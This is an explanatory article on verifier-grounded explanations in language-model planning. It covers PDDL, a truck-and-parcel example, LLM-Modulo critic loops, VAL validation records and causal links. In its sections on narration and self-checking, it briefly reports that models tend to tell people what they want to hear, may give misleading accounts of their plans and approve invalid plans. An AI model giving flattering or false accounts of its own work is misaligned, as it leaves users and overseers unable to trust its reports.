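# Verifier-grounded explanations in language-model planning loops

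## Plans, checks and two kinds of explanation

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that turns one situation into another. For most of the field's history, this was done by specialised search programs called planners. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) tested both kinds of system on 360 newly made planning tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the strongest conventional planner solved 234. Because a language model's plan is not guaranteed to be correct, Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with a separate program and discarded those that failed.

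Some systems build the same safeguard into the planning itself. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed one such design, LLM-Modulo, in *Position*. A language model suggests plans, and outside programs check them before anyone acts. A verifier is any program outside the language model that checks a plan. Its main job is to catch bad plans, but checking a good plan also produces facts about it that don't depend on the language model being right. If someone asks why the plan contains a particular step, the answer can be built from those facts or simply written by the language model. The two answers may sound similar, but the one built from the verifier's facts deserves much more trust.

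### States, actions and valid plans

The usual formal model of planning goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true when the action starts, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end.

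An action's description also determines what stays the same. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, describe the "STRIPS assumption" that nothing changes apart from the listed effects. For example, the person who describes the action of loading a parcel does not have to say that it leaves the roads open.

The formal list of actions, with their preconditions and effects, is called the domain model. This use of "model" is unrelated to language models and long predates them in planning research. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. A PDDL task consists of a domain file, which defines the types of object, the possible facts and the actions, and a problem file, which specifies the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

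Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, give the definitions in compact form. Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. Then:

- a is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that every precondition is among the facts of s;
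- carrying out a in s gives the next state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), meaning that one strikes out the deleted facts and then puts in the added ones.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. Each action aᵢ changes state sᵢ₋₁ into state sᵢ, where s₀ is the initial state. The plan is valid if each aᵢ is applicable in sᵢ₋₁ and the final state satisfies the goal G, meaning G ⊆ sₙ.

A valid plan must use only legal actions and must reach the goal, and these are separate requirements. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan executable if it meets the requirement on actions, whether or not it reaches the goal. The paper points out that the usual practice of scoring AI agents by whether they complete the task blurs this distinction, because an agent can reach the goal after taking an illegal step.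 A valid plan can still be long, wasteful or expensive.

### A parcel for the clinic

A small delivery task illustrates the definitions. A truck and a parcel are at a depot, a road runs from the depot to a clinic, and the truck's tank is empty. The goal is to get the parcel to the clinic. Four actions are available.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | truck at depot; parcel at depot | parcel in truck | parcel at depot |
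| Refuel | truck at depot | truck fuelled | – |
| Drive | truck at depot; road from depot to clinic; truck fuelled | truck at clinic | truck at depot; truck fuelled |
| Unload | truck at clinic; parcel in truck | parcel at clinic | parcel in truck |

In this little world one tank lasts exactly one trip, which is why driving makes "truck fuelled" false. In PDDL the drive action looks like this, with question marks in front of the slots that a particular truck and particular places fill:

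```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to) (fuelled ?t))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to)
               (not (at ?t ?from))
               (not (fuelled ?t))))
```

Suppose the plan is load, refuel, drive, unload. After the first two actions, the state contains four facts: the truck is at the depot, the parcel is in the truck, the road exists and the truck is fuelled. These include all three preconditions of driving, so driving is applicable. Driving removes "truck at depot" and "truck fuelled" and adds "truck at clinic", so the new state contains three facts: the parcel is in the truck, the truck is at the clinic and the road exists. Unloading is now applicable and adds the goal fact, so the plan is valid.

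Removing a step can make the plan fail in different ways. Without the refuelling step, the plan is not executable, because the truck gets loaded but a precondition of driving is missing. Without the unloading step, the plan is executable but not valid, because the parcel is still in the truck when it reaches the clinic. Swapping the first two steps, to give refuel, load, drive, unload, leaves the plan valid.

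None of this takes judgement, so a program can do it. A verifier that replays a plan against a domain model in this way is called a validator. Corrêa and colleagues used a validator called VAL.

### Two explanations of the refuelling step

Suppose a dispatcher asks why the plan has the truck refuel. The language model that wrote the plan might output: "I added a refuelling stop because the clinic is far away and it is safer to set off with a full tank." An answer drawn from the check would be more like "Driving to the clinic requires a fuelled truck. The truck was not fuelled at the start, and the refuelling step fuelled it."

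The language model's reply is the more natural of the two, and a busy dispatcher might well prefer it. But the domain model contains no distances, so no check has established that the clinic is far away. No check has tested the remark about safety or the claim about why the model added the stop, either. All of it could be true, but it is narration, which means the language model wrote the explanation without support from a check.

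The other answer makes three factual claims, each with a definite source. The domain model lists fuel as a precondition for driving, the starting state includes an empty tank, and the validator applied the effect of refuelling, a full tank, when it replayed the plan. This is a verifier-grounded explanation, meaning that a verifier's output backs each of its factual claims. It does not describe what the language model was doing when it wrote "refuel".

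The label depends on where the claims come from, and a language model may still word them. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a study of planning by dialogue, describes a system in which a separate program computes a formal explanation and a language model only translates it for the user. A validator's backing does not make an answer useful. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) offers a template that explains an action by saying that it can be executed because its precondition holds in the current state. Applied to refuelling, the template yields "the truck is at the depot, so it can refuel". A validator can confirm that this is correct, but the dispatcher wanted to know what the fuel was for.

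How far to trust narration is disputed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, gives several reasons for caution. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can change the decision. Models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, which can produce a coherent but misleading story.

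Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence on the other side in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the first model would answer a slightly different case. Explanations helped for every model, removing 11–37% of the error that the predictors made without them. But 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women in the dilemma were swapped.

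So narration carries information about how a model behaves, at least on questions of that sort. This doesn't show that narration is a good guide to whether a plan works, because a model's account of its reasoning could be perfectly accurate even if that reasoning was wrong about the fuel.

### What "why this plan?" can mean

Someone who asks "why this plan?" may want to know whether the plan works, what each step is for, or why the system chose it. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out that "why did you do that?" can also mean different things. In a long plan, the questioner may just have lost track of which later action the step supports, while in a short one the question more often means "I would have done something else". They also insist that making sense of a plan is different from explaining why a planner made its decisions.

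A validator checks whether the plan works according to the domain model. If the real truck has a flat tyre but the model doesn't include tyres, the plan is still valid.

Explaining what a step is for requires tracing what depends on it. Refuelling makes the truck fuelled, which driving needs; driving puts the truck at the clinic, which unloading needs; unloading puts the parcel where the goal requires it. Each connection is a causal link, a record that one step makes true a fact which a later step or the goal needs. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) expressed this tracing in formal logic in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*. In their system, a step has a reason to be in the plan if it achieves part of the goal or supplies a precondition of another step that itself has a reason. They add a further kind of reason for plans that break large tasks into smaller ones. An explanation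 is a proof that the step has a reason. They call such a step "necessary", but the proof only shows its role in this plan, and a different plan might manage without it. For example, if a fuelled van were standing at the depot, a plan could use the van instead of refuelling the truck.

Explaining why the system chose the plan takes more than a validator. Loading first and refuelling first are both valid, so the validator's output cannot explain why the language model put loading first. Perhaps the request mentioned the parcel before the tank, or perhaps most delivery stories in the training text start with loading. The explanation depends on the process that produced the plan. With a conventional planner, programmers can at least inspect that process. Fox and colleagues note that most planners make each choice by a fixed, repeatable mechanism, but they doubt that reciting the algorithm's steps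 would satisfy anyone. A language model does not come with a comparable record of its choices.

Planning researchers have long made this distinction. Polyak and Tate sorted the reasons behind plans into causality, dependencies and decisions, and found that researchers had paid least attention to decisions. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, separate explanations of the planning algorithm, which mainly help the people who build and debug it, from explanations in terms of the domain model, which suit the people who use the plans. Domain-model explanations are possible because one can evaluate a plan's properties without knowing how it was found. For the same reason, a validator can evaluate a language model's plan as fully as a conventional planner's.

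Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which somebody acts, and gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing obesity would still be a reason for the tax, but it would not be her motive. Whether a language model has motives in this sense is an open question, but the same distinction applies to its plans. Driving needs fuel, which is a reason to refuel whether or not it explains why the model put "refuel" in the plan.

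A validator can help answer some questions about alternative plans. If the dispatcher asks why the truck cannot simply load up and go, someone can run that shorter plan through the validator and report that driving fails because the truck lacks fuel. Fox and colleagues note that VAL already explains unmet preconditions. If the dispatcher asks why the truck should not refuel first and load second, the validator will find no error, because that plan is also valid. Choosing between two valid plans requires another standard, such as time or cost, and even if one plan is clearly better by that standard, this does not show that the system compared them.

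A check therefore gives direct evidence of whether the plan works and what each step is for, but weaker evidence of why the plan was chosen. If a system discards every plan that fails, passing the check partly explains why the dispatcher sees this plan rather than a broken one, but it does not explain why the language model proposed it.

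## How a language model and external critics produce a plan together

The simplest way to combine a language model with a verifier is to ask the model for a plan, check it and discard it if it fails. In LLM-Modulo, the design that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the system also sends the model the reasons a plan failed and asks for another. The checking programs are called critics, and a system can have many, each covering a different aspect of the plan. The "modulo" comes from SAT modulo theories, a technique in which a general-purpose logic solver works alongside specialised ones.

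### Three rounds of a delivery

Take the parcel for the clinic again, and suppose it contains medicine that should spend as little time as possible in a hot truck. The system has two critics. One is a validator. The other is a small program that flags any plan in which the truck refuels with the parcel on board. A run might go like this:

| Round | Proposed plan | Validator | Heat critic |
|---|---|---|---|
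| 1 | load, drive, unload | rejects: truck not fuelled when driving starts | no objection |
| 2 | load, refuel, drive, unload | accepts | parcel is in the truck during refuelling |
| 3 | refuel, load, drive, unload | accepts | no objection |

Each round begins with the language model proposing a plan, which may well be in ordinary English. Critics usually need a more rigid format. A validator, for instance, needs PDDL actions with named objects, while a critic that checks a timetable needs start and finish times. A component called a reformulator translates the plan into each critic's format. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using the language model for this too, with extra critics to check the syntax of the result. A syntax check will catch a missing bracket, but not a translation that adds a refuelling step the original plan lacked. It is therefore safest to carry out the translated plan,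 since the validator accepted that version.

The validator in this example is a hard critic, which checks correctness. Other hard critics might check timings or the use of limited resources. The heat critic is a soft critic, which judges style or preference. Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to act as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because the model's verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct. A critic's feedback can be as brief as "no, try again", or it can name one error, list every error or suggest a replacement for part of the plan.

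A program called the meta controller collects the critiques and turns them into the next prompt. It might send the model one critique at a time or have a language model summarise them all. It can also prompt the model for a plan quite unlike the earlier ones, which helps if the model keeps producing small variations on a bad idea.

Under the original stopping rule, the system can return a plan once every hard critic accepts it. This run could therefore have ended after round 2 with a plan that lets the medicine warm up in the truck. The third round happens only if the operator also requires the heat critic's approval. In practice, a system also needs a limit on the number of rounds, and it returns no plan if it reaches that limit first.

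People don't take part in these rounds. An expert helps write the domain model once for each domain, and the user helps specify each new problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because it would take too much of their time and risk the Clever Hans effect, in which someone who keeps nudging a model towards a better plan may end up supplying the plan. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

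### Where the guarantees come from

A planning system is sound if every plan it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. In LLM-Modulo, different components are responsible for these two properties.

Soundness comes from the hard critics. The system returns a plan only after all of them have accepted it, so if each critic accepts only plans that meet its requirement, every returned plan meets all of their requirements. This would hold even if the plans came from a program that strings actions together at random. The guarantee covers only the requirements that these critics check, as the critics define them.

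Completeness depends mainly on the model, because a critic that can only accept or reject plans cannot supply a correct one that the model never proposes. More rounds help, but less than they would if every try had the same independent chance p of success. In that case, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 problems from Blocksworld, a standard test domain that involves rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved 40% of them in one try. With p = 0.4, the formula predicts a success rate above 99.9% after 15 tries. The actual rate was 68%, and 25 tries raised it only to 72%, probably because the model had a good chance of solving some problems and almost no chance of solving others.

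A critic that wrongly rejects good plans also makes the system less complete, but not less sound. If the loop runs out of rounds, the system has found no acceptable plan, but one may still exist.

### What the loop leaves behind

If the system keeps its logs, someone explaining the delivery afterwards has more to draw on than the final plan:

- The validation record of the accepted plan gives the state after each step and the preconditions that were met.
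- The rejected plans, with the reasons for rejection, can answer some questions about alternatives without a fresh check.
- The soft critics' objections record preferences. Loading before refuelling works, but it leaves the medicine in the truck for longer.
- The list of critics that accepted the plan, together with the domain model they used, shows what kind of approval the plan has.
- The reason for stopping shows whether the critics accepted a plan or the system ran out of rounds.

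Readers can also use the log to see why the system returned a plan with refuelling first, which they can't learn from a validator's output alone. The log shows that the system already had a valid plan with loading first and ran another round after the heat critic flagged that plan.

A system that sends only "try again" back to the language model and deletes each failed plan leaves little to cite in an explanation beyond the last check.

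### Early results

The first experiments used classical planning domains and older models. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 alone produced a valid plan for about 12% of tasks on average. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts. The new names don't affect VAL's checks, so the success rate was low because the model seldom proposed a plan that worked. The few plans the system returned were still valid.

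*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) extended the loop beyond PDDL to travel planning. It used 180 requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The controller simply pasted all the critiques together. Within ten rounds, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 0% to 5% with all the critics, but only to 1.6% with the hard-constraint critics alone.

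A follow-up by Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, covered four kinds of scheduling task, again with a limit of ten rounds:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips between cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
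| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics in this study were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so any plan that passed them would also score as correct. The figures therefore measure how often the model found such a plan within ten rounds. A small change to the controller raised GPT-4o's success rate on travel planning from 21.1% to 36.1%. When a critic rejected a hotel, for example because of its minimum stay, the system deleted that hotel from later prompts.

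### Does the feedback matter?

To test whether these gains come from the model reading the objections and fixing the errors, Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback bit by bit. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains: the two versions of Blocksworld, the Game of 24 (in which the player combines four numbers to make 24), and graph colouring (in which linked points must have different colours). The verifier in each domain was a reliable outside program, and the loops with feedback ran for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

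| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Verifier, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Same prompt, up to 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Same prompt, up to 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

In the last two rows, the model received no feedback. The system repeated the original question until an answer passed, which preserved most of the gains. It also used fewer tokens per try, because the prompt didn't grow with every failure. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

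Blocksworld doesn't fit this conclusion very well. Naming the first error there raised success from 60% to 87%, and even 25 tries without feedback fell well short of that. Gundawar and colleagues also found some benefit from detail with GPT-4o-mini on calendar scheduling. A bare rejection did consistently worse than a full list of errors, while naming only the first error did about as well as the full list. Naming one specific error seems to help in at least some domains, and a longer list seems to add little.

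Detailed feedback has a clearer benefit in training. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out the state before and after every action, and used VAL to check each step. Some models received feedback only on whether a step was valid, while others also received the precondition that had failed or the effect that was wrong. The models were then tested on new problems without feedback. With the longer of two training schedules, detailed feedback raised the accuracy of Llama-3 from 89% to 94% in Blocksworld, from 49% to 64% in Mystery Blocksworld and from 72% to 79% in Logistics. With only 100 test problems per domain, a gap of five points could be due to chance. But detailed feedback gave higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, across two models, three domains and two schedules. This doesn't contradict the results from GPT-4, which received critiques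 in its prompt and was not itself changed by training on them.

These findings affect what an explanation can claim. Suppose the log shows that the validator reported an empty tank and that the next plan included refuelling. This doesn't establish that the report caused the model to add the step, because the model might have produced the same plan if the system had simply asked again. It is safer to write that the first plan failed for lack of fuel, and that the returned plan includes refuelling and passed. Writing this requires the detailed critique, which is a reason to record the details even where they don't help the model.

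### Can language models plan?

LLM-Modulo grew out of a pessimistic view of language models. The title of the 2024 paper begins "LLMs Can't Plan", and Kambhampati and colleagues argued that the models could not check plans either. They held that a model retrieves something that resembles plans in its training text instead of working out how the actions interact. The results on Mystery Blocksworld were important evidence, because renaming preconditions and effects should not affect a system that reasons about them.

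That evidence is now out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best conventional planner with a single attempt at each task, no tools and no feedback. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, the number of tasks it solved fell only from 245 to 231. OpenAI's models also improved sharply between generations. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 ordinary tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. These tasks were much harder than the ones behind the original claim. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, which most earlier studies used.

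It is no longer true in general that language models can't plan, but these results have limits. Gemini's reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, however, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with the random names. Its performance also varied by domain. In Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while an older planner called LAMA solved 34. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

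Other models do less well in other settings. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described 50 tasks in English and checked the results against PDDL models that the language models never saw. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance. When models acted one step at a time, and one inapplicable action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. An agent acting step by step could do as well by writing a full plan first and then following it, but these agents mostly acted without looking at the current state. The four models included the fairly weak Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the figures do not represent the best systems available.

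Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. A validator can reject every plan the model proposes for these tasks, but proving that no plan exists takes a different kind of program.

### Can they check their own plans?

Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not replace the external critics. When it judged its own answers, success fell in three of the four domains: from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24, from 16% to 2% in graph colouring and from 4% to 0% in Mystery Blocksworld. In a separate test it rejected 96% of correct colourings, so the loop kept discarding good answers. Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld, where it raised success from 40% to 55%, although GPT-4 still accepted 19% of the incorrect plans.

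Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-checking by majority vote over five checks raised success from 49.8% to 89.3%. Feedback from a real validator gave 91.5%. The gain depended heavily on the prompt. On problems with three to seven blocks, asking the model only to verify the plan improved success by about one percentage point. A prompt that included the domain's rules and told the model to check each precondition and write out each new state improved it by 24 points, to 79.5%. So at least some of the earlier pessimism about self-checking was probably due to how researchers had prompted the models.

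Most of the remaining mistakes were false positives, in which the model approved a plan that didn't work. These mistakes matter most for explanations because the user receives an incorrect plan with a favourable report, whereas a false rejection leads to another round. The better prompt makes the model write out preconditions and states, so the report looks very much like a validation record, but it is still narration because no program outside the model has checked it.

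There are also theoretical reasons to expect trouble with long plans. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to check long plans after training only on short ones if every effect of an action always changes something. The network can then tell whether a fact is true by counting how often the plan has switched it on and off. The delivery domain breaks this condition because the truck can refuel when its tank is already full. If it refuels twice and drives once, a simple count of two minus one gives one, as if there were still fuel, although the tank is empty. The network would have to find the last action that affected the fuel, and the paper shows that transformers are not expected to learn this in a way that extends to longer plans.

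In experiments with small networks trained on plans of up to 100 actions, accuracy on longer plans stayed high in domains that met the condition and fell in one that didn't. Those networks gave a verdict without first writing out the states, so a model that writes out every state, as Gemini did for Bohnet and colleagues, may avoid this drop in accuracy.

Model-based checking is most attractive where nobody has written formal rules. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses language models to give detailed feedback on coding, robotics and medical tasks, and reports 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Such feedback can improve results, but it does not guarantee that a claim about a particular plan is true.

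### What a verifier adds to a strong planner

The case for LLM-Modulo no longer depends on the premise that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the best planners but still failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. Its 68% success rate describes its performance across the whole set, but a dispatcher needs to know whether a particular plan is valid, which VAL can check.

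As models improve, a verifier will catch fewer errors. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) measured how often a language model's plan was still invalid after one attempt at repair. The rate was 23% for gpt-oss-20b, 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. Even 4% is one planning turn in 25, which is a lot for a system that plans all day. A verifier can also be simple and fast. In *SAGE* (2026), a planner for tasks in a simulated household, the verifier is about 250 lines of handwritten rules, and its running time is proportional to the plan's length. If it finds violations, the language model receives the list and revises the plan before anything happens in the simulator.

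Outside checks can also begin before the plan is finished, as in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), which checks a model's reasoning while the model is still producing it. At intervals, a copy of the model reads the reasoning so far and extracts the values that the checking code needs. If the code finds a violation, the system discards everything written since that point and resumes with the feedback. After five unsuccessful corrections, it returns "No solution". The method raised Qwen3-30B's completion rate on a set of telecom support tasks from 32% to 87%. However, its guarantee depends on the copy extracting the values correctly. If the copy misreads the reasoning, the code checks values that don't match what the model wrote.

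A verifier helps less with a plan's quality than with its validity. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* found that some language-model plans passed validation but took extra steps or put steps in a poor order. Catching such faults requires a critic that evaluates cost or length, or a planner that searches for better alternatives.

A verifier would be worth having for explanations even if the model never made a planning mistake. The model could still give a false account of its plan, and without the validation record, the dispatcher would have nothing to check that account against.

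When a conventional planner can handle the whole problem, it may be better to use one without a language model, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that this can be far more efficient. They argue for LLM-Modulo on problems that don't fit a planner's notation, such as planning a NASA mission, where many specialists and programs each examine one part of a proposal. Each can at most issue what the paper calls a "no objection" certificate, which clears the plan only from that critic's point of view.

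## What a plan validator computes and how its record gives reasons

The standard validator for PDDL plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox built it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans, and later extended it to help people repair plans that fail (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). When a plan fails the check, the unmet condition is itself a reason for the failure. To explain a valid plan, a program can go back through the states and work out what each step was for.

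### Replaying the parcel plan

For the plan load, refuel, drive, unload, the replay looks like this:

| Step | Preconditions, all true in the state before | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | truck at depot; parcel at depot; road from depot to clinic |
| 1. Load | truck at depot; parcel at depot | truck at depot; parcel in truck; road from depot to clinic |
| 2. Refuel | truck at depot | truck at depot; parcel in truck; road from depot to clinic; truck fuelled |
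| 3. Drive | truck at depot; road from depot to clinic; truck fuelled | truck at clinic; parcel in truck; road from depot to clinic |
| 4. Unload | truck at clinic; parcel in truck | truck at clinic; parcel at clinic; road from depot to clinic |

The validator fills in each row using only the row above it and the domain model. The finished table is the validation record, and a bare verdict of "valid" leaves out nearly all of it. If the user asks, VAL can report the whole check step by step, with a timeline of the actions and graphs of quantities such as fuel. *VAL.js*, a JavaScript package built around VAL, includes a tool called ValStep that goes through a plan state by state.

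### What VAL reports when a step fails

If the plan leaves out refuelling, the check fails at the drive. A report in VAL's style would look something like this:

```
Plan invalid
Step 2 (drive): unsatisfied precondition
Repair advice: set (fuelled truck) to true
```

The report doesn't mention unloading because the truck never left the depot, so there is no proper state in which to check that step. VAL identifies the first action whose preconditions fail, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) notes, so a plan with one reported error may well contain others. *SCOPE* (2026) uses such reports to revise both the plan and the domain model. It keeps the position of the failing action, the missing facts and the unmet goals, which are enough to write "the plan fails at step 2 because the truck has no fuel".

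Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the four language models they tested failed most often by ignoring preconditions. They advise designers to have a validator block any action that isn't applicable.

A precondition can be much more complicated than a list of three facts. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine with a long precondition for starting, where the only thing wrong is that nobody has switched the machine on. To find the part that matters, VAL uses a mapping, written φ(P, S), from a precondition P and the current state S to advice about what must change:

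- If P is a single fact, there is no advice when P is true in S. Otherwise the advice is to set P to true.
- If P requires a fact to be false and it is true in S, the advice is to set it to false.
- If P compares numbers and the comparison fails, the advice is to satisfy it, and VAL gives the current values.
- If P is a list of conditions joined by "and", VAL gives advice for each unsatisfied one, and the planner must follow all of it.
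- If the conditions are joined by "or", VAL gives advice for each of them, and following one piece is enough.

VAL treats "if X then Y" as "not X, or Y". For the failed drive, the mapping gives

φ(truck at depot ∧ road from depot to clinic ∧ truck fuelled, s₁) = set "truck fuelled" to true,

where s₁ is the state after loading. Negation swaps "and" and "or". Suppose a rule forbids driving with the tail lift down and the doors open, and both are true. Raising the lift or closing the doors would be enough, so the advice lists them as alternatives.

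Howey and colleagues also note that the advice is limited to the conditions that must hold. It doesn't include the actions that would achieve them or what else those actions might disturb. For example, "Set truck fuelled to true" doesn't specify refuelling, or whether to refuel before or after loading. In the worst case, working out a repair is as hard as planning. But when only one action could achieve the condition, the repair is obvious, and VAL can make it.

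*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) shows how this works with plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander lost in 2003. In the example, an operator wants to photograph a rock through a microscope. VAL finds that the microscope would be neither in focus nor in position. Only one action can focus it, so VAL adds that action and also proposes moving the arm that carries the microscope. But the new focusing step has an unmet precondition, and the arm movement comes too late. VAL is designed not to repair its own repairs, so that the operator can accept, reject or change them first.

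Some of the validator's advice is impossible to follow. Suppose the dispatcher also wants the truck back at the depot, and there is a road back. The plan becomes load, refuel, drive, unload, drive back. The last step fails because the first drive emptied the tank, and the advice is again to set "truck fuelled" to true. The truck can refuel only at the depot, so no action at the clinic can make that true. An explanation that rephrased this advice as "the truck should refuel before driving back" would recommend a step the domain model doesn't allow.

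### From a replay to causal links

A successful replay shows that each precondition was true when a step needed it. To explain what the steps are for, a program must also find out where each of those facts came from. It can do this in one pass through the plan:

```
for each fact in the starting state:
    supplier[fact] = START
for each step, in order:
    for each precondition p of the step:
        record the link: supplier[p] -> p -> step
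    for each fact the step makes false:
        clear supplier[fact]
    for each fact the step makes true:
        if the fact has no supplier, supplier[fact] = step
for each goal g:
    record the link: supplier[g] -> g -> GOAL
```

For every precondition and goal, this finds the last earlier step that turned the fact from false to true, or the starting state if the fact was true all along. The delivery plan has nine causal links:

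| Supplier | Fact | Where the plan needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | truck at depot | Load |
| Start | parcel at depot | Load |
| Start | truck at depot | Refuel |
| Start | truck at depot | Drive |
| Start | road from depot to clinic | Drive |
| Refuel | truck fuelled | Drive |
| Drive | truck at clinic | Unload |
| Load | parcel in truck | Unload |
| Unload | parcel at clinic | Goal |

The links into a step show why the truck can carry it out, and the links out of it show what the step is for. The dispatcher who asks why the truck refuels wants the outgoing link, and can follow the chain from there to the goal if that answer isn't enough. The same table shows that loading is in the plan because unloading needs the parcel in the truck, and that loading is unrelated to driving.

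The links only partly explain the order of the steps, so a program that explains an ordering also has to check what each step makes false. Loading and refuelling have no link between them and can swap places. Loading and driving have no link either, but loading has to come first because it needs "truck at depot" to be true, and driving makes it false. In planning terms, driving threatens the link from the starting state to loading.

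### Faults that the links reveal

Liu and colleagues sort the faults in invalid plans into missing support, incorrect ordering and threatened support. All three can affect the truck's fuel:

| Fault | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing support | load, drive, unload | no step fuels the truck |
| Incorrect ordering | load, drive, refuel, unload | the refuelling step comes after the drive that needs it |
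| Threatened support | load, refuel, drive, unload, drive back | the truck refuelled, but the first drive used up the fuel |

VAL gives the same advice each time, to set "truck fuelled" to true. To tell the cases apart, a program has to search the rest of the plan. If the fact was true earlier, the program looks for the step that made it false. If not, it looks for a later step that would make it true. If there is no such step, support is missing. The distinction matters to the dispatcher, who might otherwise reply that the plan already includes a refuelling stop.

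A valid plan can also contain steps that contribute nothing to the goal. Suppose the domain model had two more actions, fetching a hose and washing the truck, and the plan included both. Fetching the hose has an outgoing link, because washing needs the hose, but the chain ends there. The program therefore has to trace the links back from the goal and mark every step it reaches, not just check that each step supplies something. In a domain like this one, where preconditions only require facts to be true, the plan stays valid if all the unmarked steps are deleted, because none of the remaining steps relied on them.

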